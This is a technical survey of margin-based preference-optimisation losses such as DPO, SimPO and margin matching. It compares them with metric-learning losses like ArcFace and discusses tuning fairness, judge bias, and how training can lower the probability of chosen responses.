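A policy's log-probabilities at least have a unit. In SimPO, the target for the chosen response's lead over the rejected one in average log-probability per token is γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target is 0.5, so the chosen response's tokens must be about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected one's, by geometric mean. Doubling both β and γ keeps this target but makes the loss curve steeper around it. The lead still has no upper limit, because the policy can always widen it by making the rejected response less probable.

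Dividing by length makes the target equally strict for short and long responses. Without the division, a target of 1 requires a lead of 0.1 per token when both responses have 10 tokens, but only 0.002 when both have 500. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, pairs with a shorter chosen response ended up with negative margins, and their Mistral-7B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

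If you train only a small number of weights, as with LoRA, raising one pair's margin is more likely to lower another's. But the matrices LoRA adds can grow without limit, so this doesn't cap the scores either, and conflicting labels still restrain them more than LoRA does.

### Fixed targets in Llama 2 and SimPO

The appendix of *Llama 2* compares two sets of rating-based targets against using no target in Meta's helpfulness reward model. The table gives accuracy on Meta's own test pairs, grouped by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response.

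| Targets, from strongest to weakest preference | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain in ranking accuracy is at most half a point. Tripling the targets raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points where the preference was clear and lowered it by 0.7 points on the closest pairs. The scores changed more visibly, splitting into a high group and a low group, and the split was sharper with the larger targets. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on these scores and can be sensitive to such a shift, so a small gain in accuracy may not be worth the shift.

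*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms that Meta removed the margin term because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling", but gives no figures. One plausible reason is that a clearly better kind of response wins more often, so with enough comparisons a reward model can learn how much better it is without ratings. Meta's filtering may also have made the term less useful, because it removed pairs with similar responses, and with them much of the variation in the ratings on which the margin targets were based.

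SimPO uses the same target margin γ for every pair. Meng and colleagues varied γ on Mistral-7B and found that ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising with γ, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A larger γ spread out the learned margins and made the chosen responses less probable on average, which eventually made the model write worse.

Setting γ to zero also lowered the length-controlled win rate, but the size of the drop depended on the starting model. The rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% when training began from a base model fine-tuned on chats, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% when it began from the publicly released instruction-tuned model.

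### A different target for each pair

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) replaces SimPO's constant target margin with one that varies from pair to pair. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-controlled win rate of a Qwen2.5 model from 34.1% to 39.0%. For a Mistral model, the reported 6.5% gain is relative and amounts to 1.9 percentage points.

Ratings can also set a target that, unlike Llama 2's, lowers leads that are too large as well as raising those that are too small. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the difference between two ratings by a constant and converts the result to a probability, which replaces the usual label of 1. With a constant of 0.33, a difference of 9 points becomes a probability of 95% and a difference of 3 points becomes 73%. The loss is lowest at leads of about 3 and 1, respectively,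 and increases for larger leads.

Kim, Seo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. On UltraFeedback, the model scored 7.53 with margin matching and 7.40 with DPO. That difference is small for a test of 160 questions, and Meng and colleagues found that MT-bench separates methods poorly. On SHP, a set of preferences based on Reddit votes, the model scored 7.23 with margin matching and 6.49 with DPO. The DPO score was below the 6.84 the model scored before preference training. Dropping SHP pairs with small vote differences raised DPO's score to 7.08, so most of margin matching's advantage over DPO on SHP may come from reducing the influence of unreliable labels.

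Conservative DPO, which softens every label by the same amount, scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback, below ordinary DPO. In this experiment, soft labels helped only when they were based on the ratings.

People may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to rate a response consistently. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF*, Chittepu and colleagues use such comparisons to set targets, with the policy's current implicit margin on the weaker pair becoming the target for the stronger one. This target grows with the scores, so scaling up every score doesn't automatically meet it. It can also make training unstable, so they limit the target to between 0 and 10 and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

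In their main experiments, they derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The "balanced" version uses every pair equally often as the stronger one. The "random" version draws two pairs at random, so pairs with a strongly preferred response are more often the stronger one. They used UltraRM, a reward model from the makers of UltraFeedback, to compare the trained model's responses with those from ordinary DPO.

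| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against DPO (UltraRM) | Length-controlled win rate (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Constant target of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Rating difference as target | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Rating difference as weight | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Comparisons of preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Comparisons of preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

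The balanced version was almost nine points more accurate on held-out pairs than the random one, but its responses won less often. It ranked more weak preferences correctly but did worse on strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it overfitted noisy, weak preferences. As in SimPO's sweep, the setting with the best ranking accuracy did not produce the best text.

The methods ranked similarly when GPT-4.1-mini judged the preferences and training used only 5,000 pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the random version had a win rate of 12.4%, compared with 11.8% for the version that used rating differences as targets and 8.9% for DPO.

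### Should close pairs count more or less?

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) takes the opposite approach and amplifies close pairs. It first trains a reward model and records the model's margin h on every pair. It then weights each pair's DPO loss so that the best implicit margin is c·h, with c above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. This has the same effect as using a lower β for close pairs and a higher β for clear ones.

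Suppose the reward margin h is 0.5 and c is 3. The reward model predicts that 62% of people prefer the first response, but the policy learns a preference of 82%, because a label has a weight of 1.31 if it agrees with the reward model and 0.48 if it contradicts it. With the same c and a reward margin of 3, a contrary label has a weight of only about 0.003, so amplification also removes the influence of many labels that contradict the reward model. If a label contradicts the reward model by more than a set threshold, its weight returns to 1, which keeps the gradients stable.

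Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise Reddit posts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The method's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 points, depending on how randomly the model sampled text. Amplifying close pairs produced most of the benefit. Against the untrained model, amplifying close pairs alone led by 80 to 83 points, compared with 48 to 52 for damping clear pairs alone and 42 to 45 for ordinary DPO.

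AdaFace reduces the influence of hard photos when they are blurred, and margin matching gives close pairs a lower target. Both seem to conflict with Rho's rule because "close" can mean two different things. A reward model may give nearly equal scores to two proofs that differ only in one sign, even though everyone who checks them will prefer the correct one. Amplification makes sense here because the label is reliable and the model has missed something. The model can also give nearly equal scores to two poems that are equally good, so that the label records one reader's taste. AdaFace's rule makes sense in that case, since more training won't reveal a right answer.

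A small reward margin can't distinguish the two cases, just as a low probability for the right person doesn't show whether a photo is blurred or taken from an unusual angle. AdaFace uses a separate estimate of image quality to tell such photos apart. For preferences, the nearest equivalent is agreement between annotators, or their stated confidence. The summarisation data includes confidence ratings, so researchers could test whether amplification helps on close pairs with confident labels and hurts on the others.

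Rho also gives less weight to close labels that conflict with its reward model's scores, so its gains don't show that close labels are generally reliable. Margin matching likewise reduces the influence of doubtful labels, by moving their targets towards 50%. That similarity might explain why both methods beat DPO despite their opposite rules.

### Is the target more than a temperature setting?

Changing another setting can often achieve most of what a constant target margin does. DPO starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so a target of 1 raises every pair's initial gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.73. This increase is equivalent to a higher learning rate, and Adam largely cancels the increase.

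SimPO's pairs start with different margins, but there too a change in β can partly replace γ. Suppose one pair has a lead of 0.5 in average log-probability and another has a lead of −1. With β = 2 and γ = 0, the first pair's gradient weight is 0.31 times the second's. Raising the target margin γ to 1 increases this ratio to 0.52, and so does halving β to 1 while keeping γ at 0. To show that γ matters in its own right, an experiment would have to retune β after removing γ.

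The same doubt applies to some of ArcFace's gain, because the margin may partly make up for a scale that was too high for training without one. With fixed lengths, a scale of 64 and no margin, the photo in the first example has almost no influence. A scale of 16 would give it a small but not negligible push of about 0.4%. Without a margin, the network with fixed lengths was 1.0 to 6.4 points behind ArcFace, while the network with free lengths, which could adjust its own scale, was 0.5 to 2.8 points behind.

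Rho's comparison with β-DPO supports the same conclusion for preference training. β-DPO changes β from batch to batch and filters the pairs, but it doesn't set a separate target for each pair. The new method beat β-DPO by only 2 to 11 points, a much smaller lead than it had over DPO.

The best evidence that the size of a target carries information comes from Chittepu and colleagues. Their UltraRM win rate was 61.3% when they used ratings as targets, 53.7% when they used the same ratings as weights, and 54.9% when they used a constant target of 1. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 were much smaller, and UltraRM may share the preferences behind UltraFeedback's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues also cite *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which found instead that weights worked better than targets for reward models.

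Experimenters could help settle the question by shuffling the rating-based targets among the pairs as a control, tuning β and the learning rate separately for the original and shuffled versions. Both versions would have the same average target and spread, but only the original would match large targets to strong preferences. If the shuffled version did equally well, the gain would come from the overall size of the targets and not from matching them to the strength of each preference.

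## How much of the reported gain survives a fair comparison?

A new loss can also look better than it is because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the older losses they compared it with. Researchers in metric learning checked for this in 2020, after published accuracy had risen steadily for several years.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that papers often compared losses on different networks. On photos of cars, a GoogleNet network trained only on general photographs has a recall at 1 of 33.9%, and a BN-Inception network has 46.9%, so switching networks adds 13 points before any metric learning. Some papers also left out settings that mattered. One 2019 paper doesn't mention that its code froze part of the network during training, which added 2 points on bird photos according to a comment in the code. Most papers had no validation data and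 reported the best test-set accuracy seen during training, which favours whichever method was checked most often.

The older losses were also poorly implemented. Many papers copied low scores for them, some apparently from Oh Song and colleagues' 2016 work on another loss. The triplet loss implementation in that work used only a third as many triplets as there were images in the batch. A batch with four images from each of eight classes contains 2,688 triplets, of which this implementation would use about 10. It also set the target margin to 1, although the best value tends to be near 0.1. Many papers reported relative gains over such baselines of nearly 50% for the triplet loss and more than 100% for the contrastive loss, which pulls similar pairs within one distance and pushes dissimilar pairs beyond another.

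### The same losses on one network

Musgrave and colleagues trained every loss on the same network with the same image processing and batch size. For each loss, they tried 50 combinations of settings, chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. They judged each combination by cross-validation on the training classes and used the test classes only at the end. The table gives recall at 1 for some of the losses, averaged over ten runs. Normalised softmax is ArcFace's loss without the margin, and CosFace subtracts its margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle as ArcFace does.

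| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | 50.5 | 43.3 | 47.3 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 59.7 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| Triplet (2006) | 55.8 | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| Margin loss of Wu and colleagues | 54.8 | 68.2 | 65.8 |
| Normalised softmax | 58.8 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| CosFace | 59.6 | 74.7 | 70.7 |
| ArcFace | 60.2 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| Multi-similarity (2019) | 57.6 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

The best loss beats the contrastive loss by 0.4 points on birds, 4.9 on cars and 2.3 on products. Musgrave and colleagues call the progress since 2006 marginal at best. That is fair for birds but understates the gain on cars, where the 95% confidence intervals are only about half a point either way. CosFace also beats the triplet loss by 9 points on cars.

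ArcFace's gain on faces is in doubt because the loss without a margin may have had a badly chosen scale. The rows for normalised softmax and ArcFace compare the two losses with each tuned separately. Adding ArcFace's margin gains 1.4 points on birds but loses 0.5 on cars and 0.8 on products. CosFace's margin does somewhat better, with a gain of 2.1 points on cars. These data sets are much smaller than those for face recognition, so a margin may still be more useful for faces.

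Using the same setting for every method can put one of them at a disadvantage. A loss called FastAP did poorly with a batch size of 32, but with a batch size of 256 it matched most of the other losses on bird images.

Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, ran a similar test at the same time, with 14 objectives and five runs each, and also found much smaller differences than the literature had reported. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on product photos, the margin loss beat the triplet loss by 7 points when both used negatives spread evenly across distances. In Roth and colleagues' test, the lead was 1.0 point on products, 0.7 on cars and 0.2 on birds. However, Roth and colleagues searched only near the published settings, and Musgrave and colleagues object that they didn't deal with the problem of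 tuning on test data.

The choice of negatives mattered much more than the choice of loss. With the triplet loss on products, recall at 1 was 67.9% with random negatives, 73.6% with semi-hard ones and 77.4% with negatives spread across distances. The comparison therefore supports the finding about example selection but not most of the new loss's reported advantage.

Roth and colleagues also found no reliable link between accuracy on new classes and the average distance between classes in the embedding. Accuracy was higher when the embeddings varied in many directions. They encouraged this variation by sometimes replacing a negative with an item of the anchor's own class, which pushes similar items apart. With the contrastive loss, this raised accuracy on cars from 75.8% to 81.1%, a larger gain than the best new loss achieved in Musgrave and colleagues' test. The result fits Levi and colleagues'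 argument that collapsing a class to a point discards useful detail.

### Eight preference objectives, each with its own search

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did the equivalent for preference training. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO apply a loss to the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four objectives in the comparison score each response alone. ASFT, for example, treats the two responses as separate classification problems:

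log(1 + exp(−s(chosen))) + log(1 + exp(s(rejected))).

APO-Zero and NCA also have a separate term for each response. Gorbatovski and colleagues put Cal-DPO in this group, although its loss also contains a term for the difference between the two responses.

They first put all eight methods through the same two stages, imitation and then preference training. ORPO and ASFT originally combined the two stages and had no β. Separating the stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, and tuning a newly added β raised it another 3.5 points. On summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points. Both changes keep the basic comparison of responses, but their effects are larger than most of the differences between objectives in the table below.

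For each method, Gorbatovski and colleagues then tried at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates. The whole study took about 651 GPU-days, which helps explain why few authors tune their baselines this thoroughly. The table gives the best result for each method. The summaries come from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4o compared them with reference summaries. The chat columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for a Qwen2.5 model.

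| Objective | Loss uses | Summaries | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Difference | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Difference | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Difference | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Difference | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Each response | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
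| NCA | Each response | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Mostly each response | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Each response | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

On summaries, only ASFT's win rate differs clearly from the others, because with 500 comparisons a win rate near 91% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. On chat with the 8-billion-parameter model, every difference-based objective beats every single-response one, by 5.1 points on average. The two groups rank the same way with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

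Gorbatovski and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for the split at 8 billion parameters. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so the lowest p-value this test can produce is 1/70, or 0.014. That value occurs when every method in one group beats every method in the other. The test does not measure differences within a group, and the eight methods are not a random sample of possible objectives.

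A cleaner test on maths changed only how the loss used each response's score. With the score from the AlphaPO method, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 31.6% when the loss used the difference between the two responses' scores and 29.2% when it used each score separately. With a second score, using the difference also did better, by 0.9 points. With 7 billion parameters, both gaps were only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

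The shape of the loss and the target margin had little effect on chat results among the four difference-based objectives, which finished within 1.5 points of each other at 8 billion parameters. On maths, SimPO came last of the four. Its best β there was 20, the highest value in the search, which makes its loss curve almost a hinge.

Gorbatovski and colleagues picked the chat settings by AlpacaEval 2 score and then reported that score, a milder case of the practice Musgrave and colleagues criticised. They also tried just one learning rate for SimPO at 8 billion parameters. But the split between the groups doesn't depend on a single lucky setting. Averaged over each method's three best settings, the worst difference-based objective scores 25.7%, still above the best single-response objective at 22.8%.

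### Why score differences might be easier to learn

Suppose the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 2. The logistic loss on the difference pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, each with strength 0.27. ASFT's loss pushes the chosen response up with strength 0.05 and the rejected one down with strength 0.88, so it mostly lowers the pair as a whole. If both scores fall by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, both of ASFT's pushes have strength 0.38, but the chosen response still leads by 1.

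Gorbatovski and colleagues prove more generally that shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves a difference-based loss unchanged, so its gradients with respect to those scores sum to zero. A single-response loss is usually lower for some shifts than for others. They explain the gap by arguing that learning these shifts uses capacity the model could otherwise use to rank difficult pairs. A very capable model can do both, and a very weak one can't rank the difficult pairs anyway, so the gap should be largest for models in between.

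An experiment with tiny networks that score pairs of numbers illustrates this. Adding 0.9 to both numbers for half of the prompts produced an accuracy gap between the objectives that was small with one hidden unit, clear with three, and gone with more than four. Without the added constant, all the objectives were equally accurate. In the 8-billion-parameter models, the average score also varied more from prompt to prompt after difference-based training, as the explanation predicts.

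The explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because nobody measured in advance which tasks were of intermediate difficulty for which models. The gap on chat grew as model size increased from 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gap on maths grew as it increased from 7 to 14 billion. Training a much larger model on the same data would be a better test, because the gap should shrink again if the explanation is right.

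### An untuned baseline

*LSC-DPO* (2026) adjusts β during training to keep the average push near a set level. Its results show how much a comparison can depend on the baseline's β. These are its reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B. For the two adaptive methods, β is the starting value.

| Method | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
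| DPO | 19.2% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| β-DPO | 16.6% | 10.5% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% | 15.3% | 15.2% |

At the common setting of β = 0.1, LSC-DPO leads DPO by 10.4 points. When each method uses its best β, the lead is 3.5 points. β-DPO beats DPO at 0.1 but loses to it at 0.01. Even 0.01 may be too high for DPO, since Gorbatovski and colleagues' best value for a similar model was 0.003. But LSC-DPO is much less sensitive to β, which is useful to a developer who can't search for the best value.

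*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tuning in Elo points, which rescale Bradley and Terry's strengths. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the best combination of β and learning rate was 295 points ahead of the worst, so it would win about 84% of comparisons between the two. The best DPO policy was only 176 points ahead of the model before preference training, and the worst was behind it. The best settings also changed with model size and training data, so copying them from another paper doesn't make a comparison fair.

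The loss on held-out pairs does not identify good settings either. At the smallest size, 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest held-out loss gave the worst policy for chat.

A small direct test of target margins also found no clear gain over DPO. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a 52.2% win rate against DPO with a fixed target and 49.3% with ODPO's rating-based targets. With 224 prompts, both confidence intervals are about 13 points wide, so the fixed-target result is consistent with the 54.9% that Chittepu and colleagues found for a constant target.

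### A comparison with a different winner

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems and found a much larger difference between DPO and SimPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO scored 38.2% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.8%. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8%, and DPO scored 83.9%.

Li used fixed settings instead of tuning each method. If SimPO had the same β of 0.1 as the others, its γ of 0.5 required the geometric mean probability of the chosen response's tokens to be about 150 times that of the rejected response's. Meng and colleagues' recommended settings require a ratio of at most about 2. SimPO's poor result at the smaller size may therefore reflect this target more than the method. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's lead of 2 points effectively comes from one run of each method, because a software fault made repeated runs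 identical.

Li also compared 20 objectives at 1.5 billion parameters, including versions of DPO with the hinge and squared losses, and trained each five times. None was significantly better than DPO, including ORPO, which led by 4.1 points. The test corrected for 19 comparisons, and DPO's own score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a variant that varied as much would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significant. The result rules out very large gains, but not gains of a few points.

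*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs by Li's count. It covers only one model size, so it can't show whether the algorithms' ranking changes with scale.

In both fields, the exact form of a margin loss mattered less than the original papers reported, and tuning mattered more. The parallel is limited by what each study varied. The metric-learning tests included losses with quite different structures, and some of these still performed differently on the cars and products datasets. The preference comparisons cover training on fixed pairs with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The four objectives with the closest results all learn from score differences, and the gap between them and single-response objectives shows that a change in structure can still matter.

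### Judges, length and answer formats

Win rates on chat also depend on the judge. The GPT-4 version that had judged Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, was retired, so *LSC-DPO* reports new scores, judged by GPT-4.1, for the models that Meng and colleagues had released with SimPO. The model trained only by imitation scored 26.4%, ahead of SimPO at 20.1%, DPO at 16.3% and SLiC-HF at 7.7%. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who trained a similar model on the same data, found the opposite order on Arena-Hard, with 2.6% for imitation alone and 19.0% for DPO. The new evaluation doesn't show which judge is closer to human opinion, and some of the reversal may come from other differences in setup. Still, an Arena-Hard score from one paper can't serve as the baseline in another that uses a different judge.

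Judges don't always disagree this much. Mahadik and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Gemma model rank the same nine DPO settings. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for policies with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for policies with 0.6 billion, perhaps because the responses were too similar to tell apart. Even when the judges agree, they may share a bias.

A preference for long answers is one such bias. At 8 billion parameters, Gorbatovski and colleagues' difference-based objectives led by 7.4 points in raw win rate and by 5.1 points after controlling for length. At 3 billion, controlling for length cut the lead from 1.5 points to 0.5. Length thus accounts for roughly a third of the apparent advantage in the larger model and two thirds in the smaller one.

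Many of the gains in earlier sections are also close to the sampling error. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports standard errors of 1 to 2 points for its benchmark scores, including AlpacaEval 2. If two policies' errors are independent, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance, though comparing the policies on the same prompts can reduce this uncertainty.

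Maths answers can be scored without a judge, but the score can depend on how strictly the scorer enforces the answer format. Before preference training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on GSM8K when the scorer searched its text for the answer, and 10.7% when the answer had to be in the required format. A loss that teaches the format can therefore raise the strict score by many points without making the model better at maths.

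## What can go wrong in language models that margin theory does not foresee?

Some weaknesses of margin losses would remain even with perfect tuning, because a language model uses its scores differently from a classifier. A spam filter only needs to put each email on the right side of a boundary. A language model's scores are log-probabilities, and it writes text by sampling from the corresponding probabilities, which must sum to 1 over all possible responses.

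Suppose training lowers the chosen response's probability from 10% to 1% and the rejected one's from 5% to 0.01%. The chosen response was twice as probable as the rejected one and is now 100 times as probable, so the margin has grown by 3.9. But the policy now writes other responses 99% of the time, up from 85%, and the pair does not determine whether those responses are any good.

Guo, Li and Chen call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025). Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves DPO's loss unchanged, so the loss is the same whether both responses are common or rare. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the earlier three-response example for IPO has a counterpart in DPO. If the reference policy gives two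 responses equal probability and the data contain one label in favour of each, the loss is lowest whenever the two are equally probable, even if the third response has nearly all the probability.

### Why both responses can become less likely

The loss permits both probabilities to fall, but that doesn't explain why they do. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the reason from a single training step. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in which a change of the model's weights raises it fastest, and let g_r be the same for the rejected response. One step of DPO on the pair changes the weights by C(g_c − g_r), where C is positive and combines the step size, β and the push from the loss. For a small step, a log-probability changes by the product of its own gradient and the change in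 the weights:

change in log π(chosen) ≈ C(‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C(g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so the margin grows as intended. But each response's change also depends on the other's gradient, through the product g_c·g_r. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The table shows three cases with C = 1.

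| ‖g_c‖² | ‖g_r‖² | g_c·g_r | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

A developer would want only the first case. In the second, both responses become less probable. In the third, both become more probable, which is bad if the rejected response is dangerous. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which makes the second case more likely.

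The product g_c·g_r tends to be large when the responses are similar. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and the same token in a similar context contributes nearly the same vector to both sums. Yuan and colleagues analyze two responses that differ in one word, assuming that the shared words after it are more probable following the chosen word than following the rejected one. A DPO step then raises the probability of the chosen word but lowers the probability of every shared word after it, so the whole chosen response becomes less probable if the shared ending is long enough.

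Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. With "Positive." and "Negative." as the two responses, the correct answer became more probable. With "Positive sentiment." it became less probable, and with "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." it fell further. The similarity between the two gradients rose with the length of the shared ending, but the product never became large enough for the formulas to predict a fall. They suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose, so the experiment is better evidence for the role of shared words than for the exact condition.

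On Reddit summaries, with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. Methods that add a separate term for the chosen response, such as SLiC-HF, raised that response's probability.

When a language model is trained on preference pairs, the probability of the chosen response can fall along with that of the rejected one. The usual way to prevent this is to strengthen the pull on the chosen response. Xuan and colleagues described a similar problem in metric learning, the entanglement of similar images, but they repaired it by dropping the pull towards the positive example.

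### Where the lost probability goes

When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They studied it in the simplest setting they could, training with DPO on one prompt at a time, with two one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

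| Model | Preference | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The third row is harmless, because "yes" is as good an answer as "Yes". In the other rows, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

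In a simplified picture, the model stores a vector for each word and scores the word by multiplying this vector by the model's internal representation of the prompt. Suppose the vectors are single numbers on a line from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the prompt's representation by the difference, −1 − (−2) = +1. This changes the score of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −2, so "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. Training also changes the word vectors in favour of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Yuan and colleagues also prove that the chosen answer always gains in a one-word case, but they hold the prompt's representation fixed, which excludes the effect that favours "Yes".

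For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive a similarity score. If H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖².

The score has the same form as the change in the chosen response's probability under gradient entanglement, but with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that this probability will fall. Among models trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, those trained on higher-scoring groups always had larger falls, while those trained on low-scoring groups made the chosen responses more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall, so shared wording is only a rough sign of the problem in real data.

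The result that matters most for safety is that DPO made two chat models refuse unsafe requests less often, although the training was meant only to teach them to refuse. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. After training, Gemma-2B's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

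Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, after correcting for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Most of the pairs with high similarity scores had two refusals or two compliant answers, and either kind alone was enough to lower the refusal rate. A developer who wants more refusals should therefore pair refusals with compliant answers instead of ranking one refusal above another.

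### Anchoring the chosen response

Another remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen response, as SLiC-HF did in 2023. In the second row of the entanglement table, suppose this term makes the chosen response's gradient count 1.5 times as much as the rejected one's. The chosen response then changes by 1.5 · 4 − 5 = +1 and the rejected one by 1.5 · 5 − 9 = −1.5, so both move the right way. With twice the weight, the changes are +3 and +1, so the rejected response rises too. Yuan and colleagues propose weighting the chosen gradient by the rejected gradient's length divided by its own, here 3/2. For any pair, this keeps the chosen response from falling and the rejected one from rising, as long as the steps are small.

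In the refusal experiment, an added imitation term also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) combine an anchor with two other parts. One penalises very low probabilities for the rejected response's tokens, because a rejected response can still contain good grammar and sound reasoning. The other is a hinge on the chosen response's lead, multiplied by a smooth curve that reduces the push as the lead approaches the target. They trained three models on UltraFeedback. The Arena-Hard scores in the table use an instruction-tuned Gemma model's answers as the baseline.

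| Method | Llama 3B, MT-Bench | Llama 3B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 4B, MT-Bench | Qwen 4B, Arena-Hard | Gemma 4B, MT-Bench | Gemma 4B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.56 | 7.5 | 5.40 | 32.1 | 4.71 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 4.92 | 11.1 | 5.30 | 39.0 | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6 | 5.72 | 25.8 | 5.03 | 0.7 |
| SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7 | 5.93 | 39.8 | 6.15 | 13.1 |

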